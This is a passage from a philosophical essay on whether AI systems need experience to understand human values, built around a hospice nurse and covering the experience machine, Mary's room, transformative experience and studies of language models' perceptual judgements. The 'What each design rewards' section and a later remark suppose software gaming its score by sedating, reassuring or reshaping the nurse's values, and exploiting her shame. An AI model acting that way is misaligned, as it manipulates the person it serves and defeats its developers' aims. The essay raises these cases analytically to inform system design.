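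| What people imagined | Share choosing reality | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Entering Nozick's machine | 84% | 79 students |
| Leaving a machine for an undescribed life | 54% | 24 students |
| Leaving a machine for prison | 13% | 24 students |
| Leaving a machine for life as a millionaire artist | 50% | 24 students |
| Choosing for Boris, who would be far happier in the machine | about 45% | about 80 students |
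| Choosing for Boris, who would be equally happy in both | 90% | 81 people online |

Rowland's result is the most useful of these, because the two lives differ in little except whether they are real. A hedonist should think that the two lives are equally good for Boris. Participants couldn't give that answer, but those who believed it should have divided about evenly, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Rowland concludes that people can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure, which would explain the earlier results too. De Brigard's groups were so small that the 13% who chose prison were three students. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still maintains that biases explain people's reluctance to plug in, and now includes risk aversion among them.

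People may value reality mostly for the other people in it. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that 42% of 140 Americans thought they should accept a place in an experience machine. In a separate group of 101, who imagined that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. The difference is consistent with people wanting the real company of those they love, but also with hedonism, since staying behind without them would be lonely.

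Philosophers who use such surveys to argue about what is good for everyone must show how what most people want bears on what is worth wanting. A designer only needs to know what a particular user wants. Some people would plug in, so a system should not assume that the nurse would or that she wouldn't. Some students refused Nozick's machine because they had responsibilities to others. Philosophers set such answers aside because the thought experiment is about a person's own well-being, but a designer trying to learn what someone values needs to know about them. If the nurse would refuse the machine mainly because of a bias against change, the designer must still decide whether to treat that bias as a lapse or respect it.

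### Feeling honest and being honest

Integrity makes the problem clearer, because people can feel honest while deceiving themselves. Suppose the hospice installs the software that fills gaps in charts. The nurse tells herself that the entries are estimates, her colleagues agree, and within a few weeks she signs them without unease. She feels as honest as she ever did, and she sleeps better than when she left boxes blank and worried about inspectors. A system that aims at the feeling of integrity has succeeded completely, even though she valued not lying and now lies several times a week. Measuring her feelings better wouldn't reveal the problem, because her report of them is already sincere and accurate.

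The mismatch can go the other way too. An anxious nurse who accidentally writes down the wrong time may feel like a fraud for days, even though she was honest.

Meaning works in a similar way. Suppose the nurse sits up all night with a man who would have preferred to be alone but was too polite to say so. She goes home feeling that the night mattered. She would feel worse if she found out, but she would probably still want to know. If she cared only about her own experience, she would have no reason to want that. Nozick writes that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to".

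A hedonist can consistently reply that the nurse values things that aren't good for her. Honesty may be worth her while only when it makes her life or other people's lives feel better, even if she thinks otherwise. The hedonist can defend hedonism as a theory of well-being this way, but must concede that a system aimed at her experiences would not be serving her values. Somebody would then have to justify overriding those values for the sake of her well-being.

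### Vulcans

In a 2022 book, the philosopher David Chalmers separates values from pleasure by imagining Vulcans, conscious beings who feel no pleasure, pain or emotion but still pursue goals such as advancing science and helping others. A Vulcan nurse would return to a dying patient's bedside because she judged that nobody should die alone, though she would feel no satisfaction at having stayed. A system designed to make experiences feel better could not help her, but one designed to serve her values could, for example by giving her a better rota.

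Chalmers's own conclusion is about moral status. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan. Shepherd contrasts this with David DeGrazia's view of similar beings, angels who do what is right without feeling anything about it. DeGrazia doubts that they have anything at stake, or even that what they have should be called "values". Jonathan Birch replies that a rational being can have interests because it endorses its goals on reflection. Shepherd finds both the hedonist's judgement and Chalmers's somewhat compelling.

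Vulcans have values by the definition given at the start, which doesn't mention feeling. DeGrazia could object that this definition is too broad. A more practical worry is that human thinking, unlike a Vulcan's, is full of valence, down to the effort of concentrating and the pull of curiosity. A person who felt nothing about anything might soon stop pursuing goals at all. So the example shows that a being can have values without feelings, but not that people could learn what they value without them.

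### Feelings as evidence about values

John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed a position between hedonism and ignoring feelings altogether. They start from the observation that people can be wrong about their own values. Someone who says, "I thought I wanted this job, but it was only what my parents expected," is reporting a changed belief about a value. This suggests that people have beliefs about their values and correct them over time. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people do this using *reward*, by which they mean the brain's own signals of enjoyment or aversion. In their view, reward is evidence about a value rather than the value itself, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

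In their example, someone tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Next she hears that they are healthy, and thinks better of them without any new feeling, because she already values health. Finally she reflects that people tend to find insects disgusting whatever their values, so her disgust is only weak evidence about hers, and she partly discounts it. Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*.

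The same reasoning applies to the nurse's sense of loss. Suppose the hospice starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that she values being the one who stays. It expects her to feel a loss on a free evening with probability 0.8 if she does, and 0.2 if she doesn't. After she reports the feeling, the probability that she values staying is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Then it turns out that she was coming down with flu, which can make anyone miserable. Say that the two probabilities become 0.9 and 0.6. The answer falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. Her report is just as sincere as before but counts for much less. (The numbers are invented, but any numbers in which flu makes the feeling likely either way would have a similar effect.)

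If this is right, a record of only how the nurse felt is of limited use. An interviewer should also ask what the feeling seemed to be about and what else might have caused it, such as a bad night's sleep or a manager who was listening. Her reasons and ordinary facts also count as evidence, so neither she nor the hospice has to treat one strong feeling as decisive. For a hedonist, by contrast, an evening of misery is equally bad whether it came from the flu or from a lost vigil.

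### Objections to the evidence view

Experience can be evidence of our values only if there are values for it to reveal. One reader objected that talk of learning about our values implies a fixed truth that our desires gradually approach, and doubted that such a truth exists. Desires may shift as people think and live, without getting closer to anything. Wentworth, replying to a similar question, admitted that they don't yet understand what makes a belief about one's values correspond to something real, and suggested that some of these beliefs may do so and others may not. This gap is serious because, if the nurse had no settled view about volunteers until the evening she went home, her feeling may have helped to create the value it seemed to reveal, as Charles Taylor would expect.

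Explaining away also requires knowing which feelings to discount. The person eating escamoles treats her disgust as a reflex and her concern for health as a value. Someone else might see the disgust as part of a sincere conviction about what people should eat. We can't tell which interpretation is right from the feelings alone, so the evidence view needs normative assumptions, just as learning from choices does. The evidence view does at least let the person help make those assumptions, because she can say which of her reactions she stands by.

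Pain is the hardest case for the evidence view. A patient whose bones ache wants the ache itself to stop, and the ache isn't evidence of something else he values. The evidence view can accommodate this if it allows that people value some experiences for their own sake. A system could then learn that the patient wants relief from pain and aim at that. If it also learned that he would rather bear some pain than be too drowsy to talk to his daughter, it would be wrong to aim only at comfort. Experience is a goal here only because he values it, and only as far as he does. Nozick could accept this, since he thought happiness was one important thing among others.

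### What each design rewards

If the developers of the rota software trained it to make the nurse's reported feelings as good as possible, giving her back her evenings would raise the score. So would the reassuring notes, a sedative, or asking how she feels only after a good night's sleep. Training would tend to reinforce whichever of these raised the score most easily, which need not be the first. Replacing her reports with a perfect measure of valence would stop the system from raising its score by changing the report alone, but it could still do so by changing only how she feels.

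Now suppose the software's score depends on whether she gets what she values, and it uses her feelings to estimate what that is. The notes no longer help. If they would give her a 0.9 probability of saying she was content whether or not she values staying, her answer is no evidence of what she values, and the estimate stays at 0.63. The software does better by asking her when it hasn't influenced her answer, because a mistaken estimate would lead it to arrange the wrong evenings.

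This protection works only if the system accounts for the effect of its own notes, and it disappears if the developers go back to training on her ratings because her values are hard to check. The system might also gain by changing her values to ones that are much easier to satisfy, for example by gradually persuading her that a volunteer is just as good. The developers could score it by what she valued before it began to influence her, but she might since have changed her mind for good reasons. They would then need a way to tell such a change from one the system caused.

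## Whether a system must have experience to understand values

The rota software would need to understand the nurse's values well to tell whether she changed her mind for good reasons. According to the understanding claim, it can't understand them without experience of its own. It may store every word she has said about her evenings at the bedside, but it has never been tired or lost anyone, so on this view it processes her words without knowing what they mean.

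"Understanding" can mean two things here. The hospice needs software that can judge the nurse's values correctly, including in situations nobody has asked her about, such as the arrival of the volunteers. But when people say that nobody who hasn't grieved understands grief, they mean that such a person doesn't know what grief is like. An argument that software can't know this matters to the hospice only if the ignorance would make the software misjudge the nurse's values.

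### What Mary could do before she left the room

The best-known argument that description can't replace experience comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. In 1982 he imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She watches lectures on a black-and-white screen until she knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see red and how they behave as a result. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red.

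The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* divides Mary's story into three claims: she knows all the physical facts before she leaves, she learns something when she does, and she couldn't have worked it out by reasoning from what she knew. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

Critics have disputed every step. Some think Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Others think she learns an old fact in a new form, like a historian who forgets the date and then realises that today is the Fourth of July. Daniel Dennett denies that she learns anything. He argues that if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she could detect the trick by scanning her own brain and noticing that it was in the state other people's brains are in when they see blue.

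What Mary could already do in her room matters more for the hospice than which reply is right. If physical facts fix what people do, she could predict which red someone would choose for his front door and how much he would complain if the painter used the wrong one. Not knowing what red is like would not make her any worse at choosing a door for him. Likewise, a Mary who knew everything about grief except what it is like would keep the right evenings free on the nurse's rota. No real system knows as much as Mary, though, so her story doesn't show how much software could learn from the records people have.

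Jackson later rejected his own argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he points out that seeing red leaves a memory trace, and that this trace lets us know what red is like when we aren't looking at it. Someone who had a false trace but had never seen red would also know what red is like. If he is right, even knowing what something is like depends on a person's current state, not on their past experience. Nobody has shown that training on human writing produces the right state, but a system's lack of past experience wouldn't rule it out.

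### Becoming a vampire

Some experiences may be so unfamiliar that descriptions can't convey them even to the person who has to decide whether to have them. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019), Dracula appears at midnight and gives you a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire. His followers find the choice easy and describe their lives with enthusiasm, and a friend turns out to be a vampire too. L. A. Paul doesn't think their testimony settles the matter, because you can't learn from it what being a vampire would be like for you, and they may approve only because becoming vampires changed what they care about.

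Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you can't learn without having it. *Familiar transformative experiences* (Randell, 2023) explains that what you learn is what the experience is like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes who you are, including what you value. Having a child is often both. As Villiger (2024) summarises the resulting problem, someone who can't anticipate how valuable parenthood would be for her can't work out whether it is the better choice. Such change can also be gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses love, which can transform someone through a series of coffees and dinners, none of which would have changed her much on its own.

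The nurse's first night with a dying patient may have transformed her in both ways. If so, no adviser could have told her beforehand what it would be like, and a human adviser who had never done it would have had no advantage over software. Either could have told her how similar people had fared. Paul objects that someone who relies on such evidence leaves her own perspective out of one of the most personal choices she will make. That objection is a good reason to let the nurse decide for herself, but it doesn't show that software would predict her reaction any worse than her friends would.

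First-hand experience also wouldn't settle which of a person's values should count when those values change. Someone who has been both childless and a parent now judges by the values she has as a parent, just as Dracula's followers judge by the values they have as vampires.

### An adviser who has lived every life

Peter Railton and other philosophers have proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. They imagine an *ideal adviser*, a version of the nurse who knows everything about each life she could lead and tells the actual nurse what to want. The idea is attractive because her life is still judged by her own standards. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be "completely alien to the agent's own ends and goals".

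In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel distinguishes two ways the adviser could find out what each life is like. On the *report model*, she learns from accurate descriptions. On the *experiential model*, she lives each life herself. Sobel argues that neither model succeeds, so the whole approach is "unworkable".

Reports of experience are limited because readers have to supply part of the meaning from their own lives. A description that compares durian to custard and onions tells you little unless you have tasted both. A reader can also understand every word of an account of a night at a deathbed without appreciating what made it hard. Any advice she gave about such a night might then depend on how well the writer described it.

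Living the lives creates other problems. If the adviser lives them one after another, she brings her memories of the earlier lives into each new one. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who has known nothing else, which nobody can experience while remembering life in a city. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she would remember thousands of conflicting lives at once, and it is hard to see why the nurse should trust her judgement then.

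Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what someone can appreciate depends on her character. A timid person and a bold one experience public speaking differently, and no adviser can be both at once. An adviser who gave up any fixed character in order to appreciate every life would hardly be the nurse any more, so the nurse would have little reason to accept her advice.

People understand lives they haven't lived by combining what others tell them with whatever similar experience they have, and by asking questions. If understanding a life required having lived it, nobody could compare two lives fairly, and one nurse could not understand another. The two models still predict different results for a network trained on people's accounts of their lives. If reports are enough, the network should improve as the accounts get longer and more careful. If readers have to supply something from experience,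 the network's mistakes should cluster where writers leave a feeling unsaid because they expect readers to know it.

### Whether an outsider could learn the word "cruel"

John McDowell had a different reason for doubting that an outsider could understand values. In a 1981 paper, he doubted that someone who shared none of a community's concerns could learn to apply one of its thick concepts correctly to new cases. A joke at a funeral, a letter kept from a prisoner and a long silence at dinner can all be cruel, but they may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without using the word "cruel" or one like it. Philosophers call this *shapelessness*. Love seemed shapeless for Louisa, the nurse in Stuart's study, who saw the same value in holding a hand and in washing blood away.

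Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that nobody could learn a concept if the acts it covered had nothing in common. A child hears people call a limited number of acts cruel, and then uses the word correctly for acts she has never come across. Without a common feature, she would have no basis for applying the word to new acts. They also show how closely our judgements follow plain descriptions. We think an act wrong when we hear that someone broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

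A defender of McDowell can answer that the acts have cruelty in common, and that the child learns to see it by coming to share people's concern about it. Tsu argues in *Shapelessness and predication* that the reply from Jackson and his colleagues gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. But according to Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, the position commits its defenders to a radical holism, on which whether any feature counts for or against an act can depend on everything else about the situation. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, thinks value words seem to escape definition because of more general factors that have nothing in particular to do with values. For example, nobody has found a list of physical features that all games share, even though "game" isn't a moral word.

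If McDowell is right, a network with no concerns of its own should correctly judge acts that resemble ones people have already called cruel, but go wrong on new kinds of act. On Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view, a network with enough examples should judge new kinds correctly too, as the child does. It could do this even if nobody can write down the pattern, just as networks already recognise cats in photographs though nobody can state in terms of pixels what those photographs have in common.

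A network trained on human writing also differs from McDowell's outsider, because its training text includes people's arguments about what is cruel and why. Bernard Williams thought that an observer could learn to anticipate how a community uses a concept by imagining its point of view, without adopting its values. An atheist can often tell what a believer would find blasphemous. McDowell's defender could exclude a network only by adding that a being must have feelings to work out what other people are concerned about. That is the understanding claim, so shapelessness can't independently support it.

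### Whether experience leaves traces in what people say

There is also a general argument against the understanding claim, which takes the form of a dilemma.

1. Either people's experiences affect what they say and do, or they don't.
2. If they do, a rich enough record of what people say and do contains traces of their experiences.
3. If they don't, no experience has ever influenced what anyone said about it, so people's own reports are no evidence of it either.
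4. So either a system could in principle learn about people's experiences from a record, or nobody can learn about anyone else's experience by listening to them.

*Epiphenomenalists*, who included Jackson in 1982, hold that experiences have physical causes but no physical effects. Their position is close to one that implies we learn nothing from listening, which few people would accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they must say either that pain doesn't cause the belief that one is in pain, or that this belief has no physical effects, such as saying "ouch". On this view, the nurse would have told the hospice that her free evening felt like a loss even if she had felt nothing. *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014) describes the long-standing complaint that epiphenomenalism would leave us without knowledge of our own sensations.

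Epiphenomenalists answer that a single event in the nurse's brain might cause both her feeling and her report of it, which would make the report good evidence of the feeling even though neither caused the other. Similarly, a story in one newspaper is good evidence that another carries a similar story, because both came from the same event. Jackson once used this comparison but later decided that it fails, because our only way of knowing that newspapers share sources is to see how events affect what they print. Even if the answer succeeds, it doesn't support the understanding claim. The brain event would still affect what the nurse says, and a system could learn about her feeling from her words, just as her friends do.

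The weak point in the dilemma is the phrase "rich enough". Experience can affect a record without being recoverable from it. The nurse's record of 73 evenings out of 100 was affected by everything she felt on those evenings, but the hospice couldn't work out her feelings from it. Written records may also leave out too much, because people seldom write down what everybody knows and lack words for much of what they feel.

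A defender of the understanding claim can also argue that people use their own experience to interpret one another. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't determine someone's goals without assumptions about how that person thinks. When the nurse says that an evening felt like a loss, her friends fill in much of what she means from their own losses. This is the best case for the understanding claim, because it explains why experience would help someone understand her correctly. But our own experience can also mislead us. The colleague who stays late because he dreads his empty flat would probably assume that she dreads hers. A system might instead get its assumptions from what thousands of people have said about loss, though whether that works is an empirical question.

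### People who have never seen or felt pain

People blind from birth know a surprising amount about how things look. In 2019 the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 adults blind from birth and a group of sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. The participants put animals in order of size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially about everything except colour.

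The pattern of answers suggested that blind participants mostly worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. If they had instead remembered what sighted people told them, such as that elephants are grey, colour should have been the easiest feature to learn, because sighted people found it the easiest to put into words. In a later study, Bedny's group found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to know an object's usual colour but reasoned about colour in much the same way. For example, they could judge whether two things of the same kind would probably share a colour, and explain why.

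These results count against the idea that people who lack an experience use the words for it without understanding them. They also show that inference can go wrong about details that don't follow from other facts, such as an animal's exact colour. Some of the nurse's values may be similarly hard to infer. Someone could infer from her job that she wants patients to be comfortable, but not that she opens the window after a death.

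Pain is closer to felt value than colour is, and a few people are born unable to feel it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve such people. The twelve judged how much pain a face expressed about as well as other people did. But they rated pain lower than other people did when they had only a description of an injury, or a film of one in which the victim showed no reaction. This supports a modest version of the understanding claim. Experience seems to help most when the other person gives no sign of what they feel. A nurse who has never felt pain might leave a silent patient untreated for too long, but the nurse could learn to correct for this by checking which injuries other people describe as the worst.

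Neither study shows what a system with no experience at all could learn. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that people without sight can still draw on touch and other sensations, some of which carry related information. The participants who felt no pain still experienced fear and distress.

### What language models have learned about experience

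In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) ask how much explorers could learn about what a planet's vanished inhabitants saw and heard if only a huge archive of text remained. To get an idea, they had OpenAI's models of the time rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli were from written descriptions alone, such as colour codes. They compared the models' ratings with people's ratings and with how often people confused one stimulus with another.

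The best models' answers correlated closely with the human data for pitch (0.92), loudness (0.89) and colour (0.89), and moderately for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the sounds of different instruments (0.42). Some of the older human data could have been in the models' training data, but the pitch and consonant data were new. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, improved no more on colour than on pitch. Marjieh and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how much information about perception can be recovered from language, since a better model might recover more.

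Xu and colleagues asked which parts of a concept language conveys best. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared each model's answers on each scale with those of individual people. Some scales, such as how good or exciting a word seemed, had no direct connection with the senses. Others measured how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body. In 16 of the 28 non-sensory comparisons, the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of 4 of the 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of the 20 about bodily action.

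GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and bodily action. Its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales related to vision, which suggests that its training on images helped. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on colour, though the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may do badly on bodily action because people seldom describe it in words, or because it depends more on having a body. Only the second explanation favours the understanding claim.

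The non-sensory results matter more for values. The models did well at judging whether something strikes people as good or bad, which is closer to felt value than how much people use their feet to experience it. But rating the word "promise" as good is far easier than knowing which promises the nurse would keep at the end of a double shift.

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave several small open language models short prompts about colours, pitches, tastes and emotions. At each layer, or stage of processing, they measured how similar a model's internal states were for different items, and drew a map with similar items close together. In the middle layers, the maps looked much like maps drawn from people's judgements. Colours formed a wheel, and emotions were arranged by how pleasant and how intense they are. This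 structure usually faded in later layers, though it lasted better for emotion than for colour. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports the same fading for colour, and a closer match to human perception when a description contained a basic colour word. Singh and Chopra warn that a similar arrangement is not evidence of human-like perception. But a system could use such an arrangement to predict which feelings people find alike, whether or not it feels anything.

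Giving a model another sense does not necessarily make its judgements match people's. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether eight models that take in sound share people's tendency to hear some words as rounded and others as pointed. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47, against a human ceiling of 0.84, and three models showed no significant correlation.

The most relevant recent results come from *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), in which 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did a task that psychologists had given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, the models listed four related properties or situations. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and action, inner states and emotion, social life, and associations between words. For "justice", for example,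 anger at an unfair referee would be an inner state, and "law" would be a word association. The models gave many more word associations than people did and far fewer inner states.

The researchers then measured whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.38, while the answers of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The people in this study answered in German and the models in English, which might have lowered the match, but a second experiment with another set of words and categories gave almost the same result.

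The models did much better in another experiment, where the researchers asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality and thought. The best model scored 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87.

| What the researchers compared | Best model's correlation with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of musical pitches (Marjieh and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
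| Similarity of spoken consonants (Marjieh and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| How rounded or pointed words sound (*Hearing Like Humans?*) | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Ratings of nouns on 14 scales (Chlapanis and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Properties listed freely for abstract nouns (Chlapanis and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The models can say which words involve emotion when asked, but they don't mention emotion where people would. Larger models rated words more accurately, but the properties they listed were no more human-like. Models not yet trained to be chatbots listed somewhat more human-like properties, so part of the gap comes from that training rather than from a lack of knowledge.

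*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) reports a similar contrast in tests of older chatbots. The chatbots answered correctly when asked whether an act violated someone's dignity, but mostly failed to notice that dignity was at stake when the question didn't mention it. Similarly, a system at the hospice might correctly say, if asked, that the nurse could feel a loss when volunteers take over her evenings, yet draw up the new rota without raising it. The experiential model would predict this kind of mistake, because writers often leave feelings for the reader to supply. But someone can correct it by asking the system to consider feelings, which wouldn't help if the system knew nothing about them.

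In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn the missing information. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how strongly they experience about 2,400 things through each sense and part of the body. The correlation between the model's arrangement of a set of English words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings of the senses, with no ratings of action, also improved on bodily action in English, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on similar information in the form of questions and answers helped much less.

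The training gave the model the judgements of a few thousand people in a usable form, but no senses. This supports the reply that existing records are too poor, but it also shows that better records can make up for some of what is missing, which favours the data claim over the understanding claim. The result shows only that the approach can work, because how strongly people associate a word with smell is much simpler than why the nurse won't fill in the box.

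### Understanding without being moved

Caring about the nurse is a different requirement from understanding her, and some people think a system must have feelings because they want it to care. Research on *psychopathy*, a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, suggests that people can know what is wrong without being much moved by it.

Early evidence seemed to show that psychopaths lack the knowledge too. Most people think that hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders didn't draw this distinction and said that both kinds of act would still be wrong without a rule. But offenders who want to seem reformed have a reason to call everything wrong. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and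 Kent Kiehl repeated the test with 109 prisoners, but required them to sort the acts into the two kinds, so that calling everything wrong wouldn't help. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, though some components did. In a smaller 2010 study titled *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

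Sorting acts into two kinds is a crude test of moral understanding. Psychopaths also have experiences, so studying them can't show what a system without experiences would understand. It does show that having experiences doesn't guarantee caring about other people's experiences. For example, a torturer may understand pain very well and use that understanding to cause more of it.

Some philosophers would deny that psychopaths really judge anything to be wrong, because they think anyone who sincerely makes such a judgement must be at least slightly moved by it. R. M. Hare suggested that people who aren't moved use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. That may be true of psychopaths, but this sense of the word is enough for the hospice's software, which has to work out what the nurse would call dishonest and can do that without feeling ashamed. Khamassi and colleagues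 similarly distinguish *moral competence*, which is understanding human values, from *moral agency*, which involves having intentions and making moral decisions. They think a system could have the competence without the intentions.

*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that even very capable AI probably won't be conscious. It mainly uses the comparison of sneezing, where the muscles that expel the air are separate from whatever produces the feeling. It also cites Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion without feeling anything. These examples make it plausible that a system can pursue a goal well without experience. They are less helpful on whether it can understand values, because people told Deep Blue what counted as winning, and nobody can give a system the nurse's values in that way.

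The same essay says that "being conscious and valuing consciousness are different properties." A system that could suffer might take the nurse's suffering more seriously, or it might put its own first. A system that felt nothing might still protect her evenings if its developers had trained it to act on what she values. Without that training, a system that understood exactly how ashamed she would be to leave a patient alone could use her shame to fill gaps in the rota.

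## How to collect reports of experience

Suppose the hospice accepts the data claim and wants to know what the nurse's evenings are like for her, both when she stays and when a volunteer takes over. It has to decide what to ask her, how soon afterwards, and how much of her time to take. Psychologists have several methods for collecting such reports. The least demanding ones collect numbers, while those that collect descriptions need a trained interviewer and a patient participant.

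### Rating moments and rebuilding days

In *experience sampling*, a phone prompts someone several times a day to answer a few set questions about what they are doing and how they feel. The prompts can come at random, at fixed hours or after a certain kind of event, as *Development of an open-source solution to facilitate the use of one-button wearables* explains. At 11.40 pm the nurse might be prompted to rate how meaningful her current activity is, from one to five, and tap four. This takes her ten seconds, and the hospice could survey a thousand nurses for little more than it costs to survey one. Hurlburt (1997), who invented a rival method, reports in *Randomly Sampling Thinking in the Natural Environment* that such ratings have proved reliable and valid in standard tests.

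The main drawback is that prompts interrupt people. *Momentary Factors and Study Characteristics Associated With Participant Burden and Protocol Adherence* found that people rated prompts as more of a burden on days when their stress had risen or their mood was low. If the nurse ignores more prompts on such days, the record will make her life look easier than it is. Shorter prompts may help. In a year-long study, *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)*, participants found very brief prompts less burdensome than ordinary ones, though the comparison included only those who completed the year.

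A fixed scale also covers only what its designer thought to ask about. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) points out that people even treat the answer options as hints about what kind of answer the researcher expects. *How to set up a psychedelic study* (Glennon, Bird and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a widely used questionnaire that asks people how far they experienced "ego-dissolution". The term implies that they lost something, although many describe a blissful sense of being connected to everything. If the hospice asked the nurse how guilty she felt on her free evening, it would get a number for guilt even if guilt had little to do with her experience.

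The *day reconstruction method* asks people to recall the previous day, so it doesn't interrupt them. Kahneman and four colleagues introduced it in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). According to *As cold as a fish?*, a later study that used the method, participants first divide that day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, in a diary that nobody else will see. They then record when each episode began and ended, what they were doing and how they felt. This takes only one session. In the 2004 study, the answers of 909 employed women closely matched earlier findings from experience sampling.

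An episode is too long a unit to capture brief experiences, though. The colleague's request to fill in the box took less than a minute, so the nurse's diary would not record it separately. It would be part of "writing up notes, 2.30 to 3.15", which she might rate three out of five.

### One moment at a time

*Descriptive Experience Sampling* (Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge, 2010) describes a woman watching a sunset who may notice its colours one second, a pain in her knee the next, and then the pressure of her watch. If each experience lasts about two seconds, she has about 1,800 of them in an hour, and nobody can remember that many. Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES), which Hurlburt began developing in the 1970s, is a method for picking out a few at random and examining each one closely.

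The participant wears an earpiece and goes about her day. A beeper sounds at random intervals of up to an hour, usually until she has heard six beeps, which takes about three hours. At each beep she tries to notice what she was experiencing in the last instant before the sound, so her annoyance at the beep doesn't count. She takes notes immediately. Interviewers don't usually ask to see them, because they want her to concentrate on the experience and not on her wording.

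Within 24 hours, an interviewer goes through the beeps with the participant, asking repeatedly what she was experiencing at the moment of each one. First descriptions are often wrong in ways the participant can correct. A man whom Heavey and colleagues call Andrew said that he had been picturing himself driving a friend's car. When questioned, he realised that he had pictured the car from the front, in its real maroon colour, and had not seen himself.

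Suppose a beep sounds while the nurse is sitting with a dying man. The next afternoon an interviewer asks, "Were you feeling sad for him?" "I suppose I was," she says, since it would seem odd not to be. A better interviewer asks, "What, if anything, was in your experience just before the beep?" She says, "His hand. It was colder than the last time I'd held it." The interviewer asks whether there was anything else. "No. I'd have told you I was sad, but I don't think I was, just then." She reported sadness to the first interviewer because the question suggested it.

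Setting aside such expectations, which practitioners call *bracketing*, takes more than careful wording. The random beep stops the interviewer and participant from choosing moments they already think are important. Interviewers also vary their word for what they are asking about, so that no single term steers the participant. In one published set of six interviews, Hurlburt said "experience" about 250 times, "awareness" 100 times and "attention" 70 times. Interviewers treat "I don't know" as a good answer. They also avoid asking about causes, because people are often wrong about why they do things.

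Participants need practice, so researchers usually discard the first day's samples. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* (Lapping-Carr and Heavey, 2017), a study usually has four to ten sampling days, each with its own interview. After each interview, the investigators who were present write a description of each sampled moment, revise it together and leave any disagreement in the text. This workload explains why, according to Carmon and colleagues, DES studies rarely have more than ten participants.

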